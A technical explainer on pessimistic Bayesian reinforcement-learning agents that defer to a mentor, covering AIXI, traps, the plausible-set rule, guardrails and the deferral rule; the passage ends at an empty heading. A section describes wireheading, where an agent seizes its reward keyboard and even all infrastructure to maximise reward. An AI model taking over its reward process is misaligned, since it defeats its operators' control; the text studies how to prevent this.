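# Pessimistic Bayesian agents that defer to a mentor under uncertainty

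## Learning agents in unrestricted environments, and why exploring is dangerous

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting. In each round, the agent picks an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward from its environment, and over many rounds it should learn to collect more reward. It has to try actions to find out what they do, which is dangerous in an unrestricted environment, where one wrong action can do permanent damage. This problem predates pessimistic Bayesian agents, which are idealised learners designed for such environments. Each agent weighs many hypotheses about the world, plans for the worst one it still finds plausible, and defers to a trusted mentor when it is unsure. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) gave the first full design, and *Golden Handcuffs make safer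 AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gave a simpler one with sharper bounds.

### The setting

At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The *history* $h_{<t}$ is the record of all earlier steps, $a_1 o_1 r_1 \dots a_{t-1} o_{t-1} r_{t-1}$. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each next action after any history, $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$. For example, "press the left button unless the last reward was 0" is a policy. A *world-model* $\nu$ is a hypothesis about how the environment responds. It gives the probability of each next observation and reward after any history and action, $\nu(o_t r_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$.

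*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example of how odd a world-model can be. The agent observes nothing and receives a reward of 1 only when it correctly outputs "prime" or "composite" for the number of the current time step. A short program can represent this world, but no finite table of situations can.

The agent starts with a *prior*, a positive weight $w(\nu)$ for each world-model in a countable set $\mathcal{M}$, with weights that sum to 1. Bayes' rule turns the prior into the *posterior*, the agent's probabilities after it has taken the history into account:

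$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) = \frac{w(\nu)\prod_{k<t}\nu(o_k r_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)}{\sum_{\nu' \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu')\prod_{k<t}\nu'(o_k r_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)}$$

Each step multiplies a model's weight by the probability it assigned to what happened, and the denominator rescales the total to 1. Suppose two models start with weight 1/2 each, and the first gives a lever a 2/3 chance of paying out while the second gives it 1/3. After one payout the first model's weight is 2/3, and after two it is 4/5. The theorems assume that the true environment, $\mu$, is in $\mathcal{M}$.

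The *value* of a policy in a world-model is the reward it can expect from here on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,k-t} r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The factor $1-\gamma$ in front keeps values on the same scale as rewards, so a reward of 1/2 forever has value 1/2 whatever the discount. Discounting also gives the agent an effective horizon, a term used in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) and elsewhere. At $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards more than 459 steps ahead make up less than one per cent of the value.

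The last part of the setup is the *mentor*, a human or an already trusted program with its own policy $\pi^m$. The agent cannot compute $\pi^m$, but it can let the mentor act and observe its actions. Mathematically, Cohen and Hutter do not need the mentor to be any good at the task; they only need its policy to belong to a countable set over which the agent also has a prior.

### The Solomonoff prior and AIXI

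The most permissive choice of $\mathcal{M}$ is every world that a computer program could simulate. Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 how to weight them. Feed a universal computer $U$ with coin flips as its program, and ask how probable it is that the output begins with a given string $x$. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, write the answer as

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}$$

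where $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. A program ten bits shorter than another carries 1,024 times the weight. Simple regularities therefore dominate, and no computable regularity gets weight zero. The same idea gives weights $w_\nu$ over interactive world-models, and averaging the models with these weights yields a single mixture, $\xi$.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is the agent that maximises value under this mixture: $\pi^*_\xi \in \arg\max_\pi V^\pi_\xi$. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) presents it as ordinary sequential decision theory with Solomonoff's distribution in place of the unknown true one and complete histories in place of states. One standard measure of machine intelligence is expected reward over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. AIXI scores highest on it by definition, as *From AGI to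 ASI* (2026) notes.

Nobody can run AIXI, because calculating $M(x)$ exactly would require knowing, for every program, whether it will ever print $x$, and some programs run forever without settling this. One can run all programs in parallel and add $2^{-|p|}$ whenever one of them prints $x$. The running total then climbs towards $M(x)$, but one can never tell how much is still missing. Planning is even harder. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI is not even limit computable, which means that no algorithm exists whose provisional answers eventually settle on AIXI's action. One reason is that two actions may have exactly equal value without any finite calculation ever confirming it. An agent that only has to come within some $\varepsilon$ of the best value can be limit computable, but that is still far from practical. Hutter's own restricted version of AIXI considers only programs up to length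 $l$ with computation time $t$ each, and still needs time of order $t \cdot 2^l$.

Theorists still use AIXI because it isolates the problems that more computing power would not solve. Ebtekar and Cohen also regard it as an idealisation of large neural networks' bias towards simple explanations.

### When situations do not recur

Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that the environment is a Markov decision process with a finite set of states, where what happens next depends only on the current state and action. It often also assumes ergodicity, which means the agent can get from any state to any other. Under these assumptions, the agent can return to every state repeatedly and recover from any mistake.

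In the history-based setting, the agent never has the same history twice, because the history grows at every step. Cohen and Hutter mention an obvious way to stay safe in a small world, where the agent can watch a mentor and repeat only actions the mentor took in exactly the same state. This rarely helps in a complex world, because the same state hardly ever recurs. If the world also changes over time, an action that was safe for the mentor last week may be unsafe now.

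Simple exploration schemes also fail. Suppose an agent takes a random action at step $t$ with probability $1/t$, and a feature of the world appears only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The probabilities of exploring at those steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which sum to 1, so the agent can expect to test the feature only about once, even if it runs forever.

The loss of the second comfort matters more here. A *trap* is a situation from which the agent cannot recover the reward it could have had. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) takes from Hutter an example with two actions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and two possible worlds:

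| First action | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | reward 0 forever | reward 1 forever |
| $\beta$ | reward 1 forever | reward 0 forever |

*Regret* is the reward an agent loses by comparison with a reference policy, here the best policy for the world it is in. Over $m$ steps, an agent that starts with $\alpha$ has regret $m$ in World 1 and 0 in World 2, and starting with $\beta$ reverses these figures. Randomising does not help, because an agent that picks $\alpha$ with probability $p$ has expected regret $pm$ in World 1 and $(1-p)m$ in World 2, and at least one of these is $m/2$ or more. A learner is successful if its regret grows more slowly than $m$, so that its average loss per step tends to zero. No learner can succeed in both worlds, because the evidence that would tell them apart arrives only after the irreversible choice.

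Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a similar example and describes the two usual ways to avoid the problem. One is to assume that the environment has no traps. The other is to divide time into episodes and either reset the world after each one or judge each episode with earlier mistakes taken as given, so that entering a trap adds little to the calculated regret. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) uses a weaker version of the no-traps assumption called recoverability, which requires the lasting loss from earlier mistakes to shrink to zero over time. Under this assumption, sublinear regret is possible even in very general environments. Kosoy objects that such assumptions are unacceptable for a spacecraft or a surgical patient when no simulation is faithful enough to train in. She adds that many algorithms with good theoretical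 regret explore at random and so eventually enter every trap they meet.

### What it takes to become optimal in the end

If low regret is too much to ask, one can ask for less. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proposed that an agent should at least end up acting well from wherever it finds itself. A policy $\pi$ is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment $\mu$,

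$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1,}$$

where $V^*_\mu$ is the value of the best policy for $\mu$. The weak form asks only that the gap vanish on average over time. The standard is lenient, since it compares the agent with the best that anyone could do *from the agent's present history*. An agent stuck in an inescapable hell passes, as Lattimore and Hutter themselves pointed out. It is still hard to meet, and they proved that no deterministic policy meets the strong form under any computable discounting. A randomised agent can: *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents one called Inq, which explores more often the more it expects to learn, and which succeeds provided its horizon is bounded.

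Cohen, Catt and Hutter then worked out the consequences of this success. Their theorem covers any event, such as the agent being destroyed. An event is *accessible* if some recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring forever in which a fixed sequence of $k$ actions would cause the event with probability above some $\varepsilon > 0$. For a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, with probability 1, the event either happens or stops being accessible. The agent is therefore eventually destroyed or permanently loses the ability to destroy itself. They call the latter outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world has to be very confined before it cannot destroy itself. To illustrate how much confinement this can take, they note that psychiatric hospitals keep even pens away from some patients.

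The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven: the agent's value does not approach the maximum of 1. The proof relies on the "Try Everything" lemma: if a recognisable situation recurs forever, the agent must carry out each computable course of action $m$ steps long from that situation infinitely often.

To see why, suppose the agent completes the course only $n-1$ times. Consider a second world that is identical to the true one until the agent completes the course for the $n$th time, after which every reward is 1. This world is computable too, so the agent has to become optimal in it. But the agent never completes the $n$th run, so its experiences are the same in both worlds. Whenever it is one action away from completing that run, the best policy in the second world would take that action and get a value of 1. The agent doesn't take it, and by No Heaven its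 own value stays short of 1. If this happens infinitely often, the gap to the optimum never closes, which contradicts the assumption that the agent is asymptotically optimal.

Induction on $m$ rules out the remaining possibility, that the agent avoids getting within one action of completing a course. The argument first shows that the agent must take each individual action infinitely often. The agent therefore takes the first step of every two-step course infinitely often, so the argument extends to those courses, then to three-step courses, and so on.

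If the agent attempts a dangerous course infinitely often, and each separate attempt carries a risk of at least $\varepsilon$, the chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero. With a risk of one in a thousand, the chance of surviving ten thousand attempts is less than one in 20,000. A similar result holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, but only if the dangerous opportunity comes up in a positive share of all time steps. For the asymptotically optimal agents that had been proposed by then, the lemma holds even without the No Heaven assumption.

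One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, so he never found out, and he may in principle have been missing out on flying ever since. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to settle the question.

The theorem concerns behavior over infinite time, so it doesn't establish when the disaster will happen. It also rests on a very demanding premise, that the agent is optimal in *every* computable world, including worlds where stepping off a cliff for the fifth time brings a huge reward. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that has good reason to dismiss such worlds, but in an unrestricted environment, the agent's own safe experience can never provide that reason.

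### Stopping early, and learning from someone else

AIXI escapes this because it can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues show how with a small Bayesian agent whose discount factor is 0.9. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent's prior probability for 0 forever is 1/2. At the start, trying action 1 once is worthwhile, because its expected value is 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always taking action 0. Suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets 0. The probability of 0 forever is now 102/103 and another try is worth less than 0.46, so the agent takes action 0 from then on and won't find out if action 1 starts giving 1 at step 101.

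Whether this behavior is prudent depends entirely on the prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) constructs a "dogmatic" prior that puts heavy weight on a world where any departure from some chosen policy leads to reward 0 forever. AIXI with this prior follows the chosen policy, however poor, and so never gets evidence that departing from it is safe. Another prior could lead the agent into a trap. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the known remedy for this failure to converge, which is to add exploration. In Thompson sampling, for instance, the agent draws a world-model at random from the posterior and acts for a while as if it were true. This makes the agent asymptotically optimal in the weak sense, so the theorem applies to it again.

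Because the agent's own experiments are unsafe, it has to get its knowledge from another source. Kosoy sees two ways to supply it, either by writing it down formally or by putting a human in the loop. She prefers the human because much of what people know about danger is tacit. Ebtekar and Cohen likewise hold that no agent can guarantee safety alone in fully general environments.

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that leaves all exploring to a mentor and asks for help more often when it expects to learn more. They tested it on a 10×10 grid in which each cell had a one-in-five chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise wandered at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than Inq and two other exploring agents, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. It also earned more than its mentor,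 and deferred on only about 7 per cent of steps. However, the grid is a very simple environment, and an agent whose mentor can see the traps has an obvious advantage over agents that have to find them. Mentee's safety is also only partial in theory, because when it acts for itself it maximises expected reward under its posterior, with no special caution. Cohen and colleagues concede that a bad generalisation could still destroy it when it does so.

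## Pessimism as planning for the worst plausible world

When Mentee acts for itself, it averages over its world-models, so a likely gain can outweigh an unlikely disaster. Cohen and Hutter replaced the average with a minimum, so their agent judges each policy by the worst world-model it still finds plausible. The agent's behavior therefore depends heavily on how "plausible" is defined.

### The plausible set

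At each step, the agent ranks its world-models by posterior probability. It takes the most probable one, adds the next, and stops as soon as the total exceeds a fixed number $\beta$ between 0 and 1, called the *pessimism level*. The models it has collected form the *plausible set*. If $\nu^1, \nu^2, \dots$ are the models in order of rank,

$$\mathcal{M}^\beta_t = \{\nu^1,\dots,\nu^k\}, \qquad k = \min\Big\{\,j : \sum_{i=1}^{j} w(\nu^i \mid h_{<t}) > \beta\Big\}$$

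Because the posterior sums to 1, the total passes any $\beta$ below 1 after finitely many models, even if the agent started with infinitely many. The *pessimistic value* of a policy is its lowest value in any model in the set, and the agent picks the policy whose pessimistic value is highest:

$$\pi^\beta_t \in \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta_t} V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$$

The agent takes only the first action of this policy. Then it updates the posterior, rebuilds the plausible set and plans again, so it may drop a plan that looked best a step earlier.

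If the true environment $\mu$ is in the plausible set, the agent's pessimistic value for a policy can't be higher than the policy's true value. The set is certain to contain $\mu$ when $\beta$ is at least $1 - w(\mu \mid h_{<t})$, because the models left out then have less total probability than $\mu$ alone. The agent can't check this condition because it doesn't know which model is $\mu$.

Cohen and Hutter remark that the formula makes the agent look as though it believes in an adversary. This adversary can only choose one model from the plausible set and must keep it for the whole future. Their pseudocode is more pessimistic because it takes the minimum again at every imagined step. Suppose one plausible model predicts a bad Monday and a good Tuesday, and another predicts the reverse. The definition counts one good day because each model predicts one, while the pseudocode counts none because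 it uses the worse prediction for each day.

The agent chooses only among deterministic policies. Cohen and Hutter justify this on the grounds that some deterministic policy is always optimal, which is true for a single world-model but not for a minimum over several. In the trap example, where the two worlds disagree about which action gives a reward of 1 forever, each action has a pessimistic value of 0, while choosing between them by coin toss would have a value of 1/2. Excluding the coin toss is probably better here, since a pessimistic value of 0 makes the agent defer to its mentor.

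### An example with four models

Suppose the agent has four world-models left and must choose between a familiar action and a novel one. The last two columns list each action's value in each model.

| World-model | Posterior | Running total | Familiar action | Novel action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0 |

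An agent that maximises expected value takes the novel action, which is worth $0.60 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.10 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0 = 0.75$ on average, compared with 0.6 for the familiar one.

With $\beta = 0.9$, models A and B are not enough, because their total is only 0.85. The agent adds C, which lowers the pessimistic value of the novel action to 0.1, so it takes the familiar action, which is still worth 0.6. With $\beta = 0.8$, A and B are enough, and the agent takes the novel action because its pessimistic value is now 0.8. The switch comes at 0.85. Because the total has to exceed $\beta$, an agent with $\beta = 0.85$ also adds C and takes the familiar action.

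The agent ignores the weights of the models once they are in the set, so model C counts as much as model A, although A is six times as probable. It also ignores any model outside the set, however bad that model's prediction. With $\beta = 0.9$, the agent ignores D and would do so even if D predicted a catastrophe. A designer who worries about improbable catastrophes therefore needs a $\beta$ very close to 1, though how close depends on the catastrophe. An agent with $\beta$ near 0 uses only its most probable model.

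Cohen and Hutter offer a rule of thumb for what lies in between: an agent that is 99 per cent pessimistic should act on a generalisation if the evidence makes it more than 99 per cent likely to be real. The example fits this rule, since the models that favour the novel action together hold 85 per cent of the posterior. The rule is only rough because the agent ranks individual models, not the conclusions they support. If 90 models with a posterior of 1 per cent each favour some action, and a single model with 10 per cent predicts that it will be disastrous, the action is 90 per cent likely to be fine. But the single model still ranks first, so it enters the plausible set at every pessimism level.

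### What the minimum ranges over

Many older methods also plan for a worst case, but they take the minimum over something else, and the results can be very different.

A risk-averse agent dislikes spread in the outcomes, even when it knows all the odds. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reviews some methods that combine the expected return with a penalty for its variance. Cohen and Hutter's agent has no such penalty. If all its plausible models assign an action a 0.61 probability of yielding a value of 1, and 0 otherwise, the agent prefers that action to a certain 0.6. Taking the minimum value across plausible models guards against being wrong about the world, but it gives no extra protection against a danger to which those models all assign the same probability.

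In a comment on the blog post that announced Cohen and Hutter's agent, Rohin Shah described the approach as risk aversion. In his example, a robot encounters a lava tile for the first time and can't tell whether lava is good or bad. Its expected reward for the tile is 0, so averaging over the possibilities gives it no reason to walk around. To avoid the lava, the robot needs a rule that, like risk aversion, gives bad possibilities more weight than good ones. Taking the minimum over plausible models is one such rule.

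In 1994, Matthias Heger proposed a much harsher criterion, which ranks policies by their worst possible return, however improbable. García and Fernández reproduce his example of two policies with expected returns of 311 and 310, leaving aside a small term that both share. The worst possible return is 44 under the first policy and 310 under the second, so Heger's criterion selects the second, whereas a pessimistic Bayesian agent that knew the odds would select the first.

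Heger also turned the criterion into a learning rule. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the agent keeps an estimate $\hat{Q}(s,a)$, which it updates after receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) \leftarrow \min\Big(\hat{Q}(s,a),\ r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a')\Big)$$

An action's estimated value can fall but never rise, so if the action works 999 times and fails once, the failure permanently sets the estimate. Chris Gaskett tested this rule in 2003 in a simulated cliff world with random disturbances and found that such extreme pessimism can do more harm than good. He proposed a milder version, in which the agent assumes that at each future step it will, with some fixed probability, take the worst action instead of the best. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's agent, which is pessimistic about the world, this agent is pessimistic about its own future actions.

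In the setting of AIXI, an agent that planned for the worst of all computable worlds would have no basis for choosing between policies. Whatever the history so far, some computable world is consistent with it and gives a reward of 0 forever after. Every policy has a value of 0 in that world, so every policy's worst-case value is 0. The pessimism level avoids this problem by letting the agent exclude worlds that are possible but implausible.

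Robust planning still takes the minimum over possible models, but only allows for small errors in the model. Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, showed in 2005 how to plan for the worst case in a Markov decision process when the transition probabilities are known only to within some tolerance. According to *Q-Learning under Finite Model Uncertainty* (2024), most work of this kind on reinforcement learning uses a ball around a reference model, which contains every model within a chosen distance of the reference.

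This is a sensible way to treat measurement error, but Cohen and Hutter object that the planner needs approximate transition probabilities for every state. To get them, the agent would have to visit all the states, including the failures that the robust policy is supposed to avoid. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) similarly criticizes learning guarantees that tolerate an imperfect model, because they typically require the model to be nearly right everywhere, while realistic approximations are often inaccurate outside particular regions.

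Models in the plausible set must make roughly the same predictions about what the agent has already seen, but their predictions about everything else can differ widely. In the table, all four models assign the familiar action a value of 0.6, while their values for the novel action range from 0 to 0.9. The agent is therefore cautious only where it lacks evidence, and it doesn't have to enter a dangerous state to learn to be cautious there. This relies on the prior including models that predict low values in unvisited states. If every model in the class predicted high values there, the minimum would be high too.

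The most similar idea comes from economics, where Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that a person may hold a set of probability distributions and rank options by their lowest expected utility over that set. Their theory, *maxmin expected utility*, accounts for a pattern of choices that Daniel Ellsberg had described. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single estimate of the number of black balls justifies both preferences.

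Cohen and Hutter's agent makes the same choices, even though it does have a single probability distribution. Suppose it considers all 61 possible numbers of black balls equally likely and has $\beta = 0.9$. Its plausible set contains 55 of them, whichever way it breaks the ties. At least one of these 55 has six black balls or fewer, so the pessimistic chance of winning on black is at most 6/90, against 30/90 for red. By the same reasoning, "red or yellow" gets at most 36/90, against 60/90 for "black or yellow". The formal difference from Gilboa and Schmeidler is in where the set comes from. They treat it as part of the person's preferences, while Cohen and Hutter derive it from one prior, Bayes' rule and the cut-off at $\beta$. The agent's evidence therefore decides which models belong. (The later Golden Handcuffs agent gets its caution from a wider range of conceivable rewards, with no cut-off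 of this kind.)

### The optimist it came from

Cohen and Hutter adapted their pessimistic agent from an optimistic one. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) describes an agent with a finite class of world-models. Among the models that fit its history, it finds the combination of policy and model with the highest value. It follows that policy until its experience contradicts the model, then discards the model and searches again. The pessimistic agent takes the minimum over models instead of the maximum, and uses the plausible set in place of the finite class.

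The optimist succeeds because its mistakes come to light. If experience never contradicts its chosen model, then it really is getting the return that the model promised, and no other remaining model promised more. As the true environment is one of the remaining models, the agent must be acting optimally. If experience does contradict the model, the agent has one fewer to be wrong about. For a finite class of deterministic worlds, Sunehag and Hutter prove that the agent falls short of the best possible value by more than $\varepsilon$ (as a share of the maximum) on at most

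$$|\mathcal{M}|\,\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{1-\gamma}$$

steps, where $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of models. With four models, a discount factor of 0.9 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 184 steps. In random worlds, a wrong model may never be flatly contradicted, so the agent instead drops any model that makes the history much less likely than the best-fitting model does. It then becomes nearly optimal with high probability, though not with certainty, since it may drop the true model by bad luck.

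An agent that is optimal in this sense can still fall into a trap. In the four-model example, the optimist takes the novel action because its value under model A is 0.9. If D is the true model, the optimist loses everything and learns only from that loss that D is true.

A pessimist's mistakes stay hidden from it because it avoids the actions that would reveal them. If A is the true model, the agent with $\beta = 0.9$ forgoes 0.3 in value at every opportunity, and it gets no evidence against C unless someone else takes the novel action. Suppose the figures in the last column are also the probabilities that the novel action succeeds. If the mentor tries it once and succeeds, the posteriors become 0.72, 0.27, 0.01 and 0. The combined posterior of A and B now exceeds 0.9, so the pessimist takes the novel action from then on.

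### Vetoing actions instead of planning them

The same kind of caution can filter actions that another system proposes. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the idea to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. A majority may overlook a danger, but the highest estimate of harm on the committee can't be lower than the correct member's. Their *guardrail* therefore rejects an action if any plausible theory gives it a probability of harm above some limit. They use a number $\alpha$ in place of $\beta$, and count a theory as plausible if its posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it. In the four-model example, $\alpha = 0.1$ admits A, B and C, and $\alpha = 0.2$ admits only A and B. The probability that the true theory's posterior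 ever drops below $\delta$ times its prior is at most $\delta$. So if $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times that prior, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory stays in the set at every step, and the true probability of harm never exceeds $\max_{\tau} P(\text{harm} \mid \tau)$, taken over the theories $\tau$ in the set. Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a gambling game with ten actions, in which too high a reward caused a fatal explosion. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with $\alpha$ near 0 rejected almost every action, and one with $\alpha$ near 1 let the agent die often. Intermediate settings did about as well as averaging the theories' harm estimates, so the worst-case rule brought no clear practical gain in this game. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

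### Would a pessimist seize control of its rewards?

Cohen and Hutter also argue informally for pessimism by considering a failure called *wireheading*, in which an agent takes over the process that produces its rewards instead of doing what the rewards were meant to encourage. An agent might run on a computer in Oxford, where a human operator watches its work and types in the rewards. After a while, two world-models fit its experience. In the benign model, the reward equals the operator's satisfaction. In the keyboard model, it equals whatever number someone enters at the operator's keyboard.

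If the keyboard model is right, the best plan is to take over the keyboard and enter the maximum forever. To keep the keyboard secure, the agent might have to take control of all existing infrastructure. An ordinary Bayesian agent can be dangerous without believing the keyboard model, because it could benefit from seizing the keyboard as an experiment to see which model is correct and then changing its strategy.

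A pessimist with both models in its plausible set has no incentive to seize the keyboard. The pessimistic value of doing so is at most its value in the benign model, which is presumably low because the operators would not be satisfied. Honest work earns a decent reward in both models, because satisfied operators enter high numbers.

The argument needs three nontrivial premises. First, the benign model has to be in the plausible set, which depends on its posterior and on $\beta$. Second, that model has to assign a low value to *every* way of seizing control, including ways that leave the operators deceived or drugged but content. Third, honest work has to have a high value in all the plausible models. Cohen expects the mentor's demonstrations to satisfy the third premise by making the models roughly accurate about the effects of normal actions.

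A single typing error can break the first premise. Suppose the two models start equally probable and an operator mistypes a reward. If the benign model assigned that entry one hundredth of the probability that the keyboard model did, the benign model's posterior falls from 1/2 to about 1/100. An agent with $\beta = 0.95$ then plans with the keyboard model alone. A benign model that allows for typing errors would lose much less probability, but it needs a longer program and so starts with a lower prior.

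Bengio and colleagues analyse a close parallel, in which one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the system *records* harm. While the recording works, the two theories make identical predictions, so their relative probabilities don't change. For a small enough $\alpha$, both very probably remain in the plausible set until the recording first fails. If the theory about actual harm also counts tampering as harm, an agent could avoid the first act of tampering. This supports the first premise of the wireheading argument, but only while the records are accurate, because after a mistake the evidence favours the theory about records.

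Cohen guesses that preventing wireheading takes a much lower $\beta$ than a formal guarantee against human extinction would. He and Hutter point out that the case for worrying about wireheading and the case for being reassured are equally informal, and that a pessimist should demand more rigour from the reassuring one. They "do not claim to have settled" whether pessimism prevents wireheading.

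## Deferring to the mentor, and learning to match the mentor

A pessimistic agent cannot find out by itself whether the actions it avoids are good, so it needs a rule for when to let the mentor act. Under Cohen and Hutter's rule, it defers often while the mentor may still know something useful, and less and less often after that.

### The deferral rule

Besides its posterior over world-models, the agent keeps a posterior over *mentor-models*, which are guesses about the mentor's policy. It updates this second posterior only on steps when the mentor acted, because its own actions carry no information about the mentor:

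$$w'(\pi \mid h_{<t}) \propto w'(\pi)\prod_{k<t,\ q_k=1}\pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})$$

Here $w'(\pi)$ is the prior weight of mentor-model $\pi$, and $q_k = 1$ means that the agent deferred at step $k$. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random from the two posteriors, so a model with a posterior of 0.6 comes up 60 per cent of the time.
2. It computes $X$, the value that the mentor-model would have in that world-model, starting from the present history.
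3. It computes $Y$, the highest pessimistic value that any policy of its own can reach.
4. It draws a positive random number $Z$, for example uniformly from the interval $(0, 2]$.
5. If $X > Y + Z$, or if $Y = 0$, it lets the mentor choose the action. Otherwise it takes the first action of its own pessimistic policy.

Suppose $X = 0.9$ and $Y = 0.6$. The agent defers if $Z$ is below 0.3. Since $Z$ is drawn uniformly from $(0, 2]$, this happens with probability $0.3/2$, or 15 per cent.

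That is the chance for one particular draw of models. To get the overall chance of deferring at a given step, one has to average over all the draws. Take the four-model example again, with $\beta = 0.9$, so that the agent prefers the familiar action and $Y = 0.6$. Suppose the agent thinks it 80 per cent likely that the mentor always takes the novel action, and 20 per cent likely that the mentor always takes the familiar one. If it draws the second mentor-model, $X$ is 0.6 in every world-model and the agent never defers. If it draws the first, the chance depends on the world-model:

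| World-model drawn | Posterior | $X$ | Chance of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.9 | 15% |
| B | 0.25 | 0.8 | 10% |
| C | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| D | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The average over the four rows is 11.5 per cent, and multiplying by 0.8 gives a 9.2 per cent overall chance of deferring. When the mentor takes the novel action and succeeds, model A's posterior rises to 0.72, the agent rules out the second mentor-model, and $Y$ rises to 0.8. Only model A can now make the agent defer, and the overall chance falls to 3.6 per cent. For a less pessimistic agent with $\beta = 0.8$, $Y$ is 0.8 before the mentor has acted, and the chance of deferring is only 2.4 per cent.

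The agent compares the value of its own plans under the worst plausible model with the mentor's value under a model drawn at random, which may not be in the plausible set. This random draw is Thompson sampling, which can lead an agent without a mentor into traps, but here it only affects who chooses the next action.

### Why the agent adds noise

If the agent deferred whenever $X$ was greater than $Y$, it might never stop deferring. Suppose it already acts exactly as the mentor would, and two world-models remain in its plausible set. At step $t$, the second model predicts a value $1/t$ lower than the first. This difference shrinks too fast for the evidence to settle which model is right, so each keeps a posterior of about 1/2. $Y$ is the lower of the two values, so $X$ exceeds $Y$ by $1/t$ whenever the agent draws the first model. Without noise, the agent would defer on half of all steps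 forever and gain nothing. With $Z$ uniform on $(0, 2]$, the chance of deferring at step $t$ is only $1/(4t)$, so the expected number of deferrals in the first million steps is between three and four.

A fixed margin would cause the opposite problem. If $Z$ were always 0.1, the agent would ignore any mentor advantage smaller than 0.1, possibly forever. Cohen and Hutter therefore require $Z$ to have a positive probability of falling below any given positive number, so that a persistent advantage of any size will lead the agent to defer again.

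They also require $Z$ to exceed 1 with positive probability. Because $X$ is never more than 1, the agent acts for itself on those steps unless $Y$ is 0, and so it keeps collecting evidence about its own policy. With the uniform distribution, $Z$ exceeds 1 half the time.

### The zero condition

Cohen and Hutter call the case $Y = 0$ the *zero condition*. Every policy then has a value of 0 in at least one plausible model, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them. Under the ordinary comparison, with $X = 0.9$, the agent would defer with a probability of only 45 per cent and would otherwise pick a policy arbitrarily, which might be disastrous. So the agent instead defers with certainty whenever the zero condition holds.

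This means that an agent stuck in the zero condition would never act for itself again. Cohen and Hutter rule this out by assuming that the true rewards never fall below some floor $\varepsilon_r > 0$. The agent doesn't know about the floor and still treats a reward of 0 as possible, but it never receives one. The true value of its policy is therefore at least $\varepsilon_r$, whatever it does. Once its plausible models predict its own future accurately, at least one policy must have a pessimistic value above 0, so with probability 1 the zero condition holds only finitely often. Without the floor, the agent could defer forever in a world where the mentor earned nothing.

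A designer can create the floor by rescaling the rewards. Replacing each reward $r$ with $0.1 + 0.9r$ turns each value $V$ into $0.1 + 0.9V$, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A reward of 0 then stands for something worse than anything the agent has ever experienced. (Ebtekar and Cohen later based their agent on a much wider gap of this kind, and it defers when its expected value drops below a fixed threshold.)

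### What the plausible models come to agree on

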